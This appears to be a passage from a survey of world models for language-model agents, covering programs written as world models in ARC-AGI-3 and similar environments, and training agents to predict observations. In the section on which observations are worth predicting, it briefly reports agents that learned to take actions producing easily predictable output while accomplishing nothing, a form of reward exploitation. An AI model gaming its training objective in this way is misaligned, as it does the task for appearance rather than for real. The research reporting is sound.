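An agent that writes its model as a program can compute what an untried action would do, whereas a log only records what happened. The agent can simulate thousands of actions without taking a real one, and can check the program against every step in the log. Both abilities are valuable in ARC-AGI-3, where actions lower the score but computation doesn't. In a July 2026 comparison on the public games, agents that could use such a program scored between four and nine points more than an agent with the same language model and records but no program. By November, newer language models averaged at least 98.68 with or without a program, and the only remaining benefit was that agents with one took modestly fewer actions.

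### Proposing and repairing code

In WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, GPT-4 writes the rules of a grid world as a Python program, and an ordinary planning algorithm chooses actions by running it. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes the language model as building a simulation of the world rather than simulating the world itself. Once the program is correct, a new task in the same environment takes at most one call to the language model, to update the reward function, whereas an agent that reasons in text needs a call for every action.

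The agent first collects at least ten transitions by acting at random. GPT-4 reads a random sample of them and proposes one function for the dynamics and another for the reward. The system runs both functions on every recorded transition. If any prediction is wrong, GPT-4 tries to correct the program using some of the failures.

Many corrections fail, so the system soon has a collection of faulty programs and must choose which to repair next. For each one, it keeps a probability distribution for the chance that a repair will produce a program that fits all the data. If a program explains a share h of the transitions, its distribution starts as

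Beta(1 + 5h, 1 + 5(1 − h)),

and each failed repair adds 1 to the second number. The system draws a random value from every distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw. A program that explains 60% of the data starts at Beta(4, 3), which has a mean of 0.57, and one that explains 50% starts at Beta(3.5, 3.5), with a mean of 0.5. After two failed repairs, the better program is at Beta(4, 5), with a mean of 0.44, so the system will now usually try the other one.

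When the agent has little data, many programs fit it. Tang and colleagues therefore also require the program to be optimistic, meaning that it must predict that some sequence of actions leads from the starting position to a reward. Suppose the task is to open a door with a key, and the agent has never earned a reward. GPT-4 might write a reward function that gives a reward for touching the key. This function is wrong, but it leads the agent to the key, where the agent learns something useful.

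WorldCoder learned a version of Sokoban with two boxes in far fewer steps than deep reinforcement learning, which took over a million. Tang and colleagues also report that WorldCoder can carry its knowledge to new environments by editing its code. But the method assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the agent sees the whole state as a list of objects. The lever-and-door environment violates the second assumption because the latch is hidden. No program that WorldCoder could write would fit the outcome of every push, so it would stop after 50 rounds of repair and keep the best program it had found.

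### Noise and hidden state

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models Atari games with hundreds of small programs instead of a single one. One program might set the player's horizontal speed to −2 when the player presses left on a platform. Another might predict that the player dies after touching a skull.

A language model writes each small program as ordinary deterministic code. The system then converts the output into probabilities, with a peak at the predicted value and a little probability everywhere else. Where a program makes no prediction, every value gets the same probability. The system combines the programs by multiplying their probabilities:

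p(o | history) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(o | history)^θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the weight of program i. For example, one program with weight 1 might give the door a 90% chance of opening, and another with weight 0.5 might give it a 90% chance of staying shut. The combined odds of opening are 9 × (1/9)^0.5, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. An optimiser chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable, and the system deletes programs whose weights are too low. It can therefore discard a bad rule without rewriting the good ones.

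Each program reads the whole history so that it can account for hidden state. A program for the door, for example, could check whether the agent has pulled the lever. Piriyakulkij and colleagues considered using a shared hidden state instead, but adding a variable to it, such as how long the player has been falling, would have changed the inputs and outputs of all the other programs.

PoE-World was tested on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to collect a key. It started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames from each game, and the one from Montezuma's Revenge never earned a reward. After at most 3,000 steps of its own, the agent got the key in five of nine attempts. A standard model-free method never got it, even after 20 million steps. WorldCoder's program for this game had fewer than 100 lines and incorrectly allowed the player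 to fly, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000 lines. In Pong, PoE-World's agent did better than the others with little practice but still lost by about 12 points on average.

The agent reached the key in five of nine attempts, even though its model predicted the complete next observation correctly in only 31% of test frames. Part of the reason was a set of hard constraints that excluded physically impossible scenes. Without them, the agent reached the key in only two of nine attempts, although accuracy was almost the same, at 30%. Nine attempts are too few to measure the effect well, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues give the plausible explanation that the constraints keep even wrong predictions realistic enough for a long plan to work.

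### Where code fits

Code suits environments with discrete rules. A rule such as "a released latch lets the door open" takes one line and applies to rooms the agent has never seen. A single step that contradicts the rule can show that it is wrong, and the agent then knows roughly which line to fix. Li and colleagues add that code gives exactly the same results each time it runs, so anyone can check the world model separately from the language model that wrote it.

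A program is a poor model when the results of an action do not follow from a few rules that the agent can state. PoE-World predicts how objects move but not what they look like. It also needs a detector to turn each image into a list of objects, and the researchers had to patch the detector by hand for both games. Even with that help, they consider Atari too complex for any learnable program to simulate perfectly. For instance, their model predicts that a falling player will move generally downward, but not the exact physics of landing. *Code World Model* (2026) describes an approach in which a coding agent maintains a program for the world's rules and a learned video model turns the program's state into realistic images. Text can be just as difficult, since no short program could predict the pages a web search returns.

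### Four functions and a replay

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are close to ideal for code, because they are deterministic and show a grid of coloured cells. Tycho is a coding agent for these games that can write a program for each one as it plays. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, described it in July and added a second study in November. The program must contain four functions:

- `init_state` turns the first frame of a level into a state.
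- `transition` takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
- `render` turns a state into the frame that the agent should see.
- `outcome` classifies a state as ongoing, level complete or game over.

In simplified form, a program for the lever-and-door environment and the code that checks it could look like this:

```
def init_state(first_frame, level):
    return State(room="door", released=False, open=False)

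def transition(s, action):
    if action == "walk":
        s.room = "lever" if s.room == "door" else "door"
    if action == "pull" and s.room == "lever":
        s.released = True
    if action == "push" and s.room == "door" and s.released:
        s.open = True
    return s

def render(s):
    if s.room == "lever":
        view = "lever"
    else:
        view = "open door" if s.open else "closed door"
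    return {"view": view, "wall colour": UNKNOWN}

def outcome(s):
    return "level complete" if s.open else "ongoing"

def replay(record):
    s = init_state(record.first_frame, record.level)
    for action, frame in record.steps:
        s = transition(s, action)
        for part, predicted in render(s).items():
            if predicted != UNKNOWN and predicted != frame[part]:
                return "mismatch", action
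    return "all steps match", s
```

The state includes the latch, which never appears in a frame. Tycho therefore builds the state once, at the start of a level, and updates it with each recorded action. Rebuilding the state from each new frame would lose the information that the agent had pulled the lever.

The program makes no prediction about the wall colour, so the replay doesn't check it. In Tycho, a program can abstain on any cell, such as one that hasn't scrolled into view yet. The harness reports the share of cells that the program predicts, so that a program cannot look good by abstaining on almost everything. It also doesn't score steps in which nothing changed and the program predicted no change, because otherwise a program could score well by always predicting no change.

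Sometimes an agent knows how a display works but can't yet tell exactly what it will show next. The program can then return up to five alternative frames. In the game tu93, a bar of 64 cells shows the share of moves left, rounded to a whole cell. When the bar drops to 63 cells after one move, the move limit could be anything from 43 to 127, so the next frame could show 61, 62 or 63 cells. It shows 61, which narrows the limit to between 43 and 51.

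To plan, a search algorithm starts from the state at the end of the replay and tries sequences of actions in the program until `outcome` returns "level complete". The shortest such sequence from the start of the example is "walk, pull, walk, push". Tycho stores the frame it predicts after each action and stops recommending the plan if the real frame differs.

A program can match every recorded step and still be wrong. After one successful run, for example, it might contain the rule that the door opens on the second push. The search would then return "push, push", but in a fresh copy of the rooms the door would stay shut. Those two actions would be enough to disprove the rule.

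Lehmann and colleagues describe a case from the game ls20, which GPT-5.6 Sol played through Tycho. The agent saw a shape that it had coded as the number 179 turn into 461 on touching a pattern coded as 282. Since 179 + 282 = 461, it proposed that the game adds the numbers, but noted that several other operations would also fit. Addition would have given 231 at the next contact, but the result was 413. After further contacts, the agent arrived at a lookup table of 24 shapes, which agrees with the game's source code. Its final program matched all 394 steps graded in the replay. But the agent had never run out of moves, and the program has no code for losing a life, so the program could not have predicted a "game over".

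### Who should write the program, and when?

Lehmann and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare four arrangements on the 25 public games. In all of them, one instance of Claude, called the actor, chooses every action and can consult the full record of the game. In the first arrangement, the actor has no executable world model. In the second, it writes one itself. In the third, a separate instance, called the builder, writes the program when the actor asks for it. In the fourth, the builder writes and repairs the program automatically whenever the replay finds an error, at each new level, and after a "game over".

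| | No model | Actor writes it | Actor may delegate | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHAE | 79.07 | 85.36 | 88.49 | 83.07 |
| Levels completed, out of 183 | 157 | 162 | 166 | 162 |
| Transitions predicted correctly before the action | – | 13.9% | 16.2% | 88.1% |
| Level completions predicted before the action | – | 21.1% | 20.0% | 77.7% |
| Calls to the builder | – | – | 147 | 1,192 |
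| Approximate cost | $6,110 | $7,660 | $6,510 | $9,020 |

Tycho gets most of its score without the program. Its actor scored 79.07 without a world model, while Opus 4.8 scored 4.79 on the same games in ARC Prize's Standard harness. The actor probably did better because it had a complete record, files that lasted from level to level, and Python to analyse them.

Delegation added another 9.42 points, and the gain was still at least 7.63 points when the researchers left out any single game. The ranking of the three arrangements that use a program is less certain. When the researchers resampled the games, the 95% interval for delegation's lead over automatic repair ran from −6.73 to 16.44 points. They also ran each arrangement only once, so the interval does not account for variation between runs.

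Even so, it is surprising that automatic repair did not come first, since its programs predicted the next frame much better. The 88.1% figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because it covers only actions for which a working program already existed. That was true of 52% of actions with automatic repair, compared with 89% when the actor wrote the program and 84% with delegation. If a missing program counts as a wrong prediction, the gap is smaller but still large, with automatic repair at 45.5%, the actor's own programs at 12.4% and delegation at 13.5%.

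Automatic repair also used up calls to the language model. It left seven games unfinished, five of them because the agent reached its limit of 3,500 calls. Only one game across the other three arrangements ended that way. With a higher limit, automatic repair might have scored better.

Finally, the agents rarely acted on what their programs could compute. With automatic repair, 5.9% of actions agreed with a plan from Tycho's planner, compared with less than 1% in the other two arrangements. These figures are lower bounds and exclude any search code the agents wrote themselves. Still, the best-performing actors had inaccurate programs and hardly used the planner. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that writing a program may have helped these actors by serving as structured scratch work.

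### Right mechanics, wrong goal

An agent can predict its environment well and still fail, as happened in the game sk48. In the run with delegation, the builder wrote a simulator of a gripper and some blocks, and repeatedly reported that the simulator reproduced every observed step. But the agent had not completed a level, so it had never seen a solved one. It guessed from symbols at the edge of the screen that the goal was to arrange the blocks by colour in a horizontal row. It then guessed a vertical row, and after that several variants that also involved the gripper. The simulator could reach each of these arrangements, so the search always returned a long plan. The actor tried these plans, but the level did not end. After 13 calls to the builder and 314 actions, the agent had not completed any of the eight levels.

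In the lever-and-door example, the equivalent mistake would be to pair a perfect `transition` function with an `outcome` function that returns success when the agent stands in the lever room. The accurate `transition` function makes the mistake more harmful, because the agent can plan efficiently for the wrong goal.

The same arrangement worked in cd82, where the agent has to copy a target pattern by moving paint droppers over a canvas. By the fifth level, its program had matched all 38 graded transitions from the first four and correctly predicted when a level would end. It also drew the new level's first frame exactly. The search found a sequence of 13 actions, and the actor used it to finish the level on its first attempt. Here the target was visible on the screen, and four completed levels had confirmed that the agent had to copy it.

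Every action gives evidence about the mechanics, but only the end of a level gives direct evidence about the goal. On about half of the levels that the Opus 4.8 agents completed, the July version of Tycho recorded the wrong frame as the final one, so the agents often did not see the finished board. The error affected all four arrangements, and Lehmann and colleagues cannot tell how the agents would have played without it.

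The failure in sk48 happened under delegation, and automatic repair completed all eight levels of the same game, so the failure does not explain why automatic repair scored lower than delegation. It shows only that accurate transitions are not enough.

A program that is wrong in places can still produce a working plan, as long as it is right along the plan's route. On one level of the game tu93, the agent reduced the 64×64 frame to a map of 9 by 13 rooms, with hazards and a move limit, and made no prediction for the row that displayed the remaining moves. A search of 189 positions found a 13-action route, which the agent followed to the end of the level.

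Among stronger models, too, the agent with less accurate programs played at least as well. With delegation, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100.00 on the public games. Opus 5 needed fewer actions, 6,641 compared with 7,766 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its programs matched only 70.3% of graded transitions at the end of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's matched 99.5%.

### Is it the program or the testing?

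Tycho's comparison varied who wrote the program, while Sergey Rodionov varied what the agent had to do with it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) combined several ideas in one agent, which solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and scored 58.12. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) then tested which of those ideas mattered by building four versions of a simpler agent, all of which could run Python.

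The simplest version of the agent keeps a written description of the game. The next must also maintain a program that models the game. Another must regularly simplify that program, for instance by replacing special cases with shared rules. The last version adds templates with fixed functions and tools that replay the record, and its program must reproduce every frame exactly. The table shows RHAE from one run per game.

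| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Requiring the agent to maintain a program lowered its score in three of the four settings. An agent with only a written description could still write a quick script when it needed one, and did not have to spend effort keeping a simulator up to date. The version that tested its program scored highest in all four settings, which suggests that the benefit comes from checking the program against the record. But that version also received the templates, so the table does not isolate the effect of testing. Weighted by price, the testing version used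 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the version with only a written description.

Some of these differences are small enough to be luck. In one game, GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 4.76 with the tested program and 90.56 with the written description, although the tested program scored up to 100 on that game in other settings. This one game lowered the tested program's average by 3.4 points relative to the written description's, more than the 2.3 points that separate the two averages in the opposite direction.

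These aids were less necessary with a stronger model. In a later test at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level with only a written description and scored 95.97. The tested version scored 98.77 but used more than three times as many weighted tokens.

The Schema harness, which also has its agent write hypotheses as programs, has a similar reported score of 98.98, but Lehmann and colleagues point out that this score comes from a different procedure. Schema's developers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, reran the games that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the better result for each. The harness searches for plans only in programs that reproduce the whole record, and cancels any queued actions once a prediction fails.

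Repeating failed games and keeping the better result can only raise an agent's score. An agent that scored either 0 or 100 on each game, with equal probability, would average 50 in a single run but 75 if it could repeat its failures once. Schema's 98.98, which was scored under such a rule, is therefore not comparable with Tycho's 88.49, which comes from a single run of Opus 4.8 on each game.

### The comparison after scores reached the ceiling

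In November 2026, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison of the four arrangements with two newer models from OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5). This time, they ran each combination of model and arrangement three times. They had corrected the recording error and changed the actor so that it can commit to several actions at once and have the harness stop the sequence as soon as a frame differs from the program's prediction.

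The agents finished 1,196 of 1,200 games. All 16 combinations, including those without a world model, had average RHAE scores between 98.68 and 100.00, so the scores no longer distinguished them. The table shows the average number of actions over all 25 games, with the cost of a run in brackets. The human baselines add up to 17,135 actions, and the best known route through all the games takes 5,499.

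| Model | No model | Actor writes it | Actor may delegate | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 ($26) | 6,623 ($35) | 6,531 ($91) | 6,516 ($164) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 ($49) | 6,763 ($62) | 6,449 ($161) | 6,277 ($335) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 ($142) | 8,092 ($146) | 8,247 ($134) | 7,050 ($460) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 ($164) | 7,234 ($158) | 7,177 ($160) | 6,791 ($449) |

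Totals for the same combination varied by several percent between runs, so the researchers also compared the arrangements game by game. The two GPT models used 2% to 6% fewer actions with a program than without one, whoever wrote it. The two Claude models used fewer actions only with automatic repair, about 14% fewer for Fable 5.2 and 6% fewer for Opus 5.5.

The reason is that the Claude models did not write programs for Tycho unless the harness required it. In 12 runs where the actor could decide whether to call the builder, they called it once in total. Their results in the first three columns of the table are in effect repeats of play without an executable world model, apart from any search code they wrote on their own. The GPT models used the program in every run. Under automatic repair, between 42% and 79% of each model's actions matched a plan from the planner, compared with 5.9% for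 Opus 4.8 in July. Agents took fewer actions in the arrangements where they followed plans, but the researchers did not test whether the plans caused the reduction.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, letting the actor write the program saved 251 actions for an extra $13, or about five cents per action. Automatic repair saved 737 actions for an extra $286, or about 39 cents per action. RHAE does not count the cost of computation, so the extra spending is worthwhile if only the score matters. Otherwise, it is not worthwhile when actions are quick, safe and inexpensive, but it may be when each action takes hours or could break something.

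A perfect score cost $2,986 in July, in a run with Opus 5. GPT-6.2 Sol has since achieved one for about $31, in a run where the actor wrote the program. The two runs took almost the same number of actions. The saving comes partly from the cheaper model and partly from the new harness, which makes fewer calls per action.

All these results come from the public games, and Lehmann and colleagues used five of them to develop Tycho and ten to choose how much the November models should reason. All four of those models came out after the games, and nobody has checked whether their training data included them. Three runs show roughly how much the newer models' results vary, but the July ranking is still based on one run of each arrangement. The arrangements might score differently again on harder or unseen games, particularly games in which an agent cannot reach a near-perfect score by reasoning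 directly from its records.

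## Does training an agent to predict observations make it act better?

Tycho's agents had to learn each game while playing it, without any change to their weights. Training can put knowledge of an environment's dynamics into the weights beforehand. Developers usually train agents only on what to do, but since late 2025 several groups have also trained them to predict what the environment will return. In most of these experiments, this raised the share of tasks the agents completed, often by three to nine percentage points. In others, it had no effect or ruined the agent. Most of the evidence comes from models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading systems.

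### What standard training leaves out

Developers typically train a language-model agent by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, and by reinforcement learning. In both cases, the model reads observations from the environment, but the loss covers only the tokens the agent is supposed to write. Developers call this masking the observations.

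In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the agent attempts the same task several times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58. Training then makes every action in the successful attempt more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often with weak models. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, and often fewer than 15% of its attempts succeeded.

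The alternative is to add a second term to the loss:

L = L_policy + λ L_obs, where L_obs = −Σₜ log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

L_obs is the standard objective for fitting an explicit world model, but here the same network both predicts and acts. The weight λ sets how much prediction counts. Suppose an agent in the lever-and-door environment pushes the door, walks to the other room and runs out of time.

| Text | Written by | In L_policy? | In L_obs? |
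|---|---|---|---|
| "Get through the door." | User | no | no |
| "push" | Agent | yes, weighted by A | no |
| "The door stays shut." | Environment | no | yes |
| "walk" | Agent | yes, weighted by A | no |
| "You see a lever." | Environment | no | yes |

If the model gave the first reply a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.9, L_obs is 1.20 + 0.11 = 1.31, so the model learns mostly from the push that failed. If every other attempt failed too, the model learns only from L_obs.

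The agent doesn't need to predict observations once it is in use, and it doesn't train on imagined rollouts as Dreamer does. So any benefit must come from how learning to predict changes the weights that also choose actions.

### Learning to predict first

Demonstrations mostly show what happens when an expert acts well. An agent that learns to book flights from them may never see the error message for an invalid date. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore return to each situation in the demonstrations, have the model propose other actions, carry these out and record the results. They use the results in two ways. In "implicit world modeling", the model learns to predict the results before it learns to imitate the expert. In "self-reflection", the model uses the results to explain why the expert's action was better than the others, then trains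 on the explanation together with the expert's action.

The researchers tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments, including websites, household tasks and travel planning. Implicit world modeling beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment, with the same number of training steps. The gains ranged from 0.9 to 18.4 points, with a median of 4.3. Self-reflection also beat imitation every time, and did much better than implicit world modeling in travel planning, where the agent has to satisfy many constraints at once. In three environments, the researchers then applied the same reinforcement learning to all the agents, and those trained on early experience stayed ahead. On a web benchmark, the advantage persisted in a model with 70 billion parameters.

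A later attempt to reproduce implicit world modeling produced almost no improvement. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used the method to train Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Success in familiar rooms rose from 84.9% to 85.6%, compared with a rise from 78.1% to 82.8% in the original experiment. Their imitation baseline was already better than the original agent with prediction training, so there may have been less room to improve.

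In Yu and colleagues' own method, the model reasons in text and then writes a prediction. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to the actual observation, even if the wording differs. A separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, measures the closeness. For structured replies from tools, the reward depends on overlapping words instead. The training uses no demonstrations and no information about whether the agent completed its task.

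The prediction stage alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. On τ²-Bench, where the agent handles customer service requests, it raised Qwen3-8B's from 31.9% to 38.8%. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents reached 87.9% in ALFWorld and 43.7% on τ²-Bench, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for agents that had skipped the prediction stage. In ALFWorld, human judges who did not know which model had written each prediction accepted 11% of predictions before training and 67% after.

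When Yu and colleagues trained the same models to predict the exact tokens instead, success fell to 2.8% in ALFWorld and 27.9% on τ²-Bench. Reinforcement learning afterwards restored performance, but left the ALFWorld agent no better than one that had never trained on prediction. One possible cause is that recorded observations come without reasoning, so the models trained this way learned to answer immediately, but the researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation.

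Rewarding predictions for their meaning can also fail. When the researchers had a language model grade the predictions, it gave full marks to one that said only that the next observation would describe what was on the countertop. The agent trained on these grades completed 3.6% of its tasks. The training data also matter, because 43% of the untrained agent's actions in ALFWorld were invalid. Yu and colleagues normally remove most of the examples that are easy to predict. When they left these in, the agent completed 3.1% of tasks in familiar rooms after training on data the untrained agent had collected, and 22.0% after training on data from a script that made no invalid moves.

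### Learning both at once

Three methods from 2026 add prediction to reinforcement learning itself, using the attempts that the agent makes anyway. ECHO, the simplest, applies the combined loss above with λ = 0.05 and skips the harness's warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model soon memorises. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes PaW, which uses a different loss for observations and gives prediction less weight as the agent succeeds more often. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) alternates between the two objectives, with a separate prediction update at fixed intervals. The table shows success rates with GRPO.

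| Method | Test | Model | Reward only | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | 100 held-out terminal tasks | Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| ECHO | 100 held-out terminal tasks | Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| ECHO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3-8B | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| ECHO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3-14B | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| ECHO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3-8B, after demonstrations | 7.6% | 7.9% |
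| PaW | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| PaW | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| PaW | WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| PaW | WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| TAPO | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8% | 76.4% |
| TAPO | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 83.6% |
| TAPO | WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8% | 66.2% |
| TAPO | WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 73.7% |

Shrivastava and colleagues describe the Terminal-Bench results as a doubling, but each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The gain for Qwen3-14B is probably real, but the gain for Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. The gains on the held-out tasks are more certain.

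ECHO made almost no difference to the Terminal-Bench performance of the model that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations. On the held-out tasks, Qwen3-8B with ECHO and no demonstrations scored 63.7%, about the same as the model with demonstrations and ordinary reinforcement learning (63.5%). An agent may therefore learn from prediction some of what it would otherwise learn from an expert, such as what to expect from a failed build.

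### Which observations are worth predicting?

Much of what an environment returns is unpredictable and irrelevant, such as a random product code in an online shop. The usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives a token, puts the most weight on these tokens. At p = 0.01, this loss pushes up the token's score with a strength of 1 − p, or 0.99. PaW uses the loss 1 − p, which pushes with a strength of p(1 − p), or about 0.01. PaW also ignores any token whose probability is already above 0.2.

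Whether PaW worked depended on the choice of loss. When −log p replaced PaW's own loss, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 68.5% in ALFWorld and 57.2% in WebShop, which is worse than without training on prediction. Yet TAPO uses −log p on the same model in the same environments and reports gains. The difference is most likely due to how much each method trains on prediction. PaW's weight on prediction is close to 1 when the agent rarely succeeds, while TAPO limits how often it trains on prediction. Shrivastava and colleagues, who also use −log p, found that weights between 0.01 and 0.05 worked and that progress stalled or reversed at 0.1. At 0.2, some agents ended up taking actions that produced easily predictable output but accomplished nothing. The papers average their losses differently, though, so the weights aren't strictly comparable.

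Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, doubt that agents should predict tool replies at all. Search results depend on rankings that the agent cannot see, and test results depend on the state of the files. The agent can also get the true reply by calling the tool. Their model instead predicts whether each proposed action will advance the task, explore usefully or waste effort, and rewrites wasteful actions before they run. Depending on the agent, the average score across six benchmarks was 3.2 to 6.7 points higher than with the best of three other methods.

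This argument applies mainly to agents that would use predicted replies instead of real ones. Training a model to predict observations can be useful even if the agent never uses the predictions. But the model still has to learn to predict details that don't matter, and the PaW experiment shows that this can do more harm than good.

### Together or in stages?

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) compared joint and staged training directly in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version on the actions only, one on actions and observations together, and one on all the observations first and then all the actions. They then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning, with no observation loss. The table shows how often the agents solved a Terminal-Bench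 2.0 task in a single attempt, and how often they solved it at least once in 16 attempts.

| Fine-tuning | 4B, one attempt | 4B, 16 attempts | 8B, one attempt | 8B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Actions and observations together | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Observations, then actions | 5.3% | 16.9% | 11.9% | 23.6% |

The three versions scored about the same before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the jointly trained version was ahead at 4B. At 8B, it was somewhat less reliable on single attempts but solved 24 of the 89 tasks at least once, compared with 21 for each of the others. The staged version had just as much practice at prediction but gained nothing from it. The differences are small, and the standard errors (about 0.5 points for one attempt and 1.0 to 1.4 for 16) don't include variation between training runs.

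A likely reason is that training on actions alone makes a model lose knowledge of its environment. After action-only fine-tuning, the model predicted terminal output worse than it had before any fine-tuning, so an action-only stage may undo an earlier prediction stage. Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage, since Shrivastava and colleagues found that it barely changed how well their models predicted. That would explain why the prediction stage helped in Yu and colleagues' work, where it came just before reinforcement learning. Early Experience fits this explanation less well, because its prediction stage also comes before imitation. However, its data include the results of the agent's own mistakes, which expert sessions lack.

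Order matters in another way too. A model that learned actions first and then trained only on observations solved no tasks at all.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues also tried ECHO's loss during reinforcement learning, starting from the 8B model fine-tuned on actions. With the loss, the model's single-attempt success rate was 9.6%, compared with 12.3% without it, although it solved slightly more tasks when given 16 attempts. This partly agrees with ECHO's own results, in which the loss did little to improve the single-attempt score of a model already trained on demonstrations.

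### What causes the gains?

An agent trained to predict observations might act better because it has learned what its actions do. It might also improve because prediction training gives it feedback on every step, instead of one reward per attempt, and more practice with the environment's style of text. To tell these explanations apart, Lu and colleagues corrupted the prediction targets for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

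| Prediction target | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Actual next observation | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Observation that followed a different action | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Training agents to predict observations produced gains of 7.9 points in ALFWorld and 8.0 points in WebShop. When the observations were matched with the wrong actions, the gains were only 2.2 and 0.6 points, even though the observations had the right format and provided just as much feedback. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on the link between an action and its result.

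Mismatched pairs also teach the agent falsehoods, and the resulting harm could hide a real benefit from the format. In the terminal experiments, fine-tuning on mismatched observations cut single-attempt success from 7.9% to 3.7%, while fine-tuning on unrelated computer logs left it at 7.9%. These tests were run before reinforcement learning, when observation training gave no advantage, so they show the harm but not what caused the later gain. A better control would be to run reinforcement learning with well-formed text that is irrelevant to the agent's actions.

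Yu and colleagues' control avoids the problem of false pairs. They trained a model on the same data for the same time, but rewarded it for any well-formed prediction, right or wrong. It reached 15.1% in ALFWorld, compared with 13.0% for the untrained model and 32.6% for the one rewarded for accuracy. On τ²-Bench the three scores were 32.2%, 31.9% and 38.8%. In a similar comparison in the Early Experience paper, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to. Training on these explanations lowered its WebShop success from 47.3% to 25.0%, while training on explanations based on actual results raised it to 58.2%.

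So the agents seem to benefit from learning the dynamics, but what they learn may be fairly basic. After Yu and colleagues' training, the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. Knowing which commands an environment accepts is part of knowing its dynamics, and it can prevent many failures without helping the agent predict the results of a long plan.

More frequent feedback probably matters most where rewards are very rare. With ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B succeeded in only 4.0% of WebShop tasks because it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. With PaW, it succeeded in 62.2%. Prediction gave the model something to learn until it began to succeed and could learn from rewards. Lu and colleagues tested corrupted targets on a different model, so their results don't show whether accurate observations were necessary here.

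Observation training can also change how an agent explores. After reinforcement learning, the 8B terminal agent that had trained on observations still varied the options and file paths in its commands more than the action-only agent did. This variety gives repeated attempts a better chance of finding a solution. Making the action-only agent's choices more random did not eliminate this difference.

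### Does it transfer to unseen environments?

In ALFWorld, the gains are often larger in rooms the agent did not train in. Yu and colleagues' prediction stage raised success after reinforcement learning from 79.2% to 90.1% in new rooms and from 82.1% to 86.7% in familiar ones. Also in new rooms, PaW raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success from 66.7% to 76.3%, and Early Experience raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 63.3% to 78.1%. However, Early Experience raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 0.9 points on a tool-use test with missing functions and other changes.

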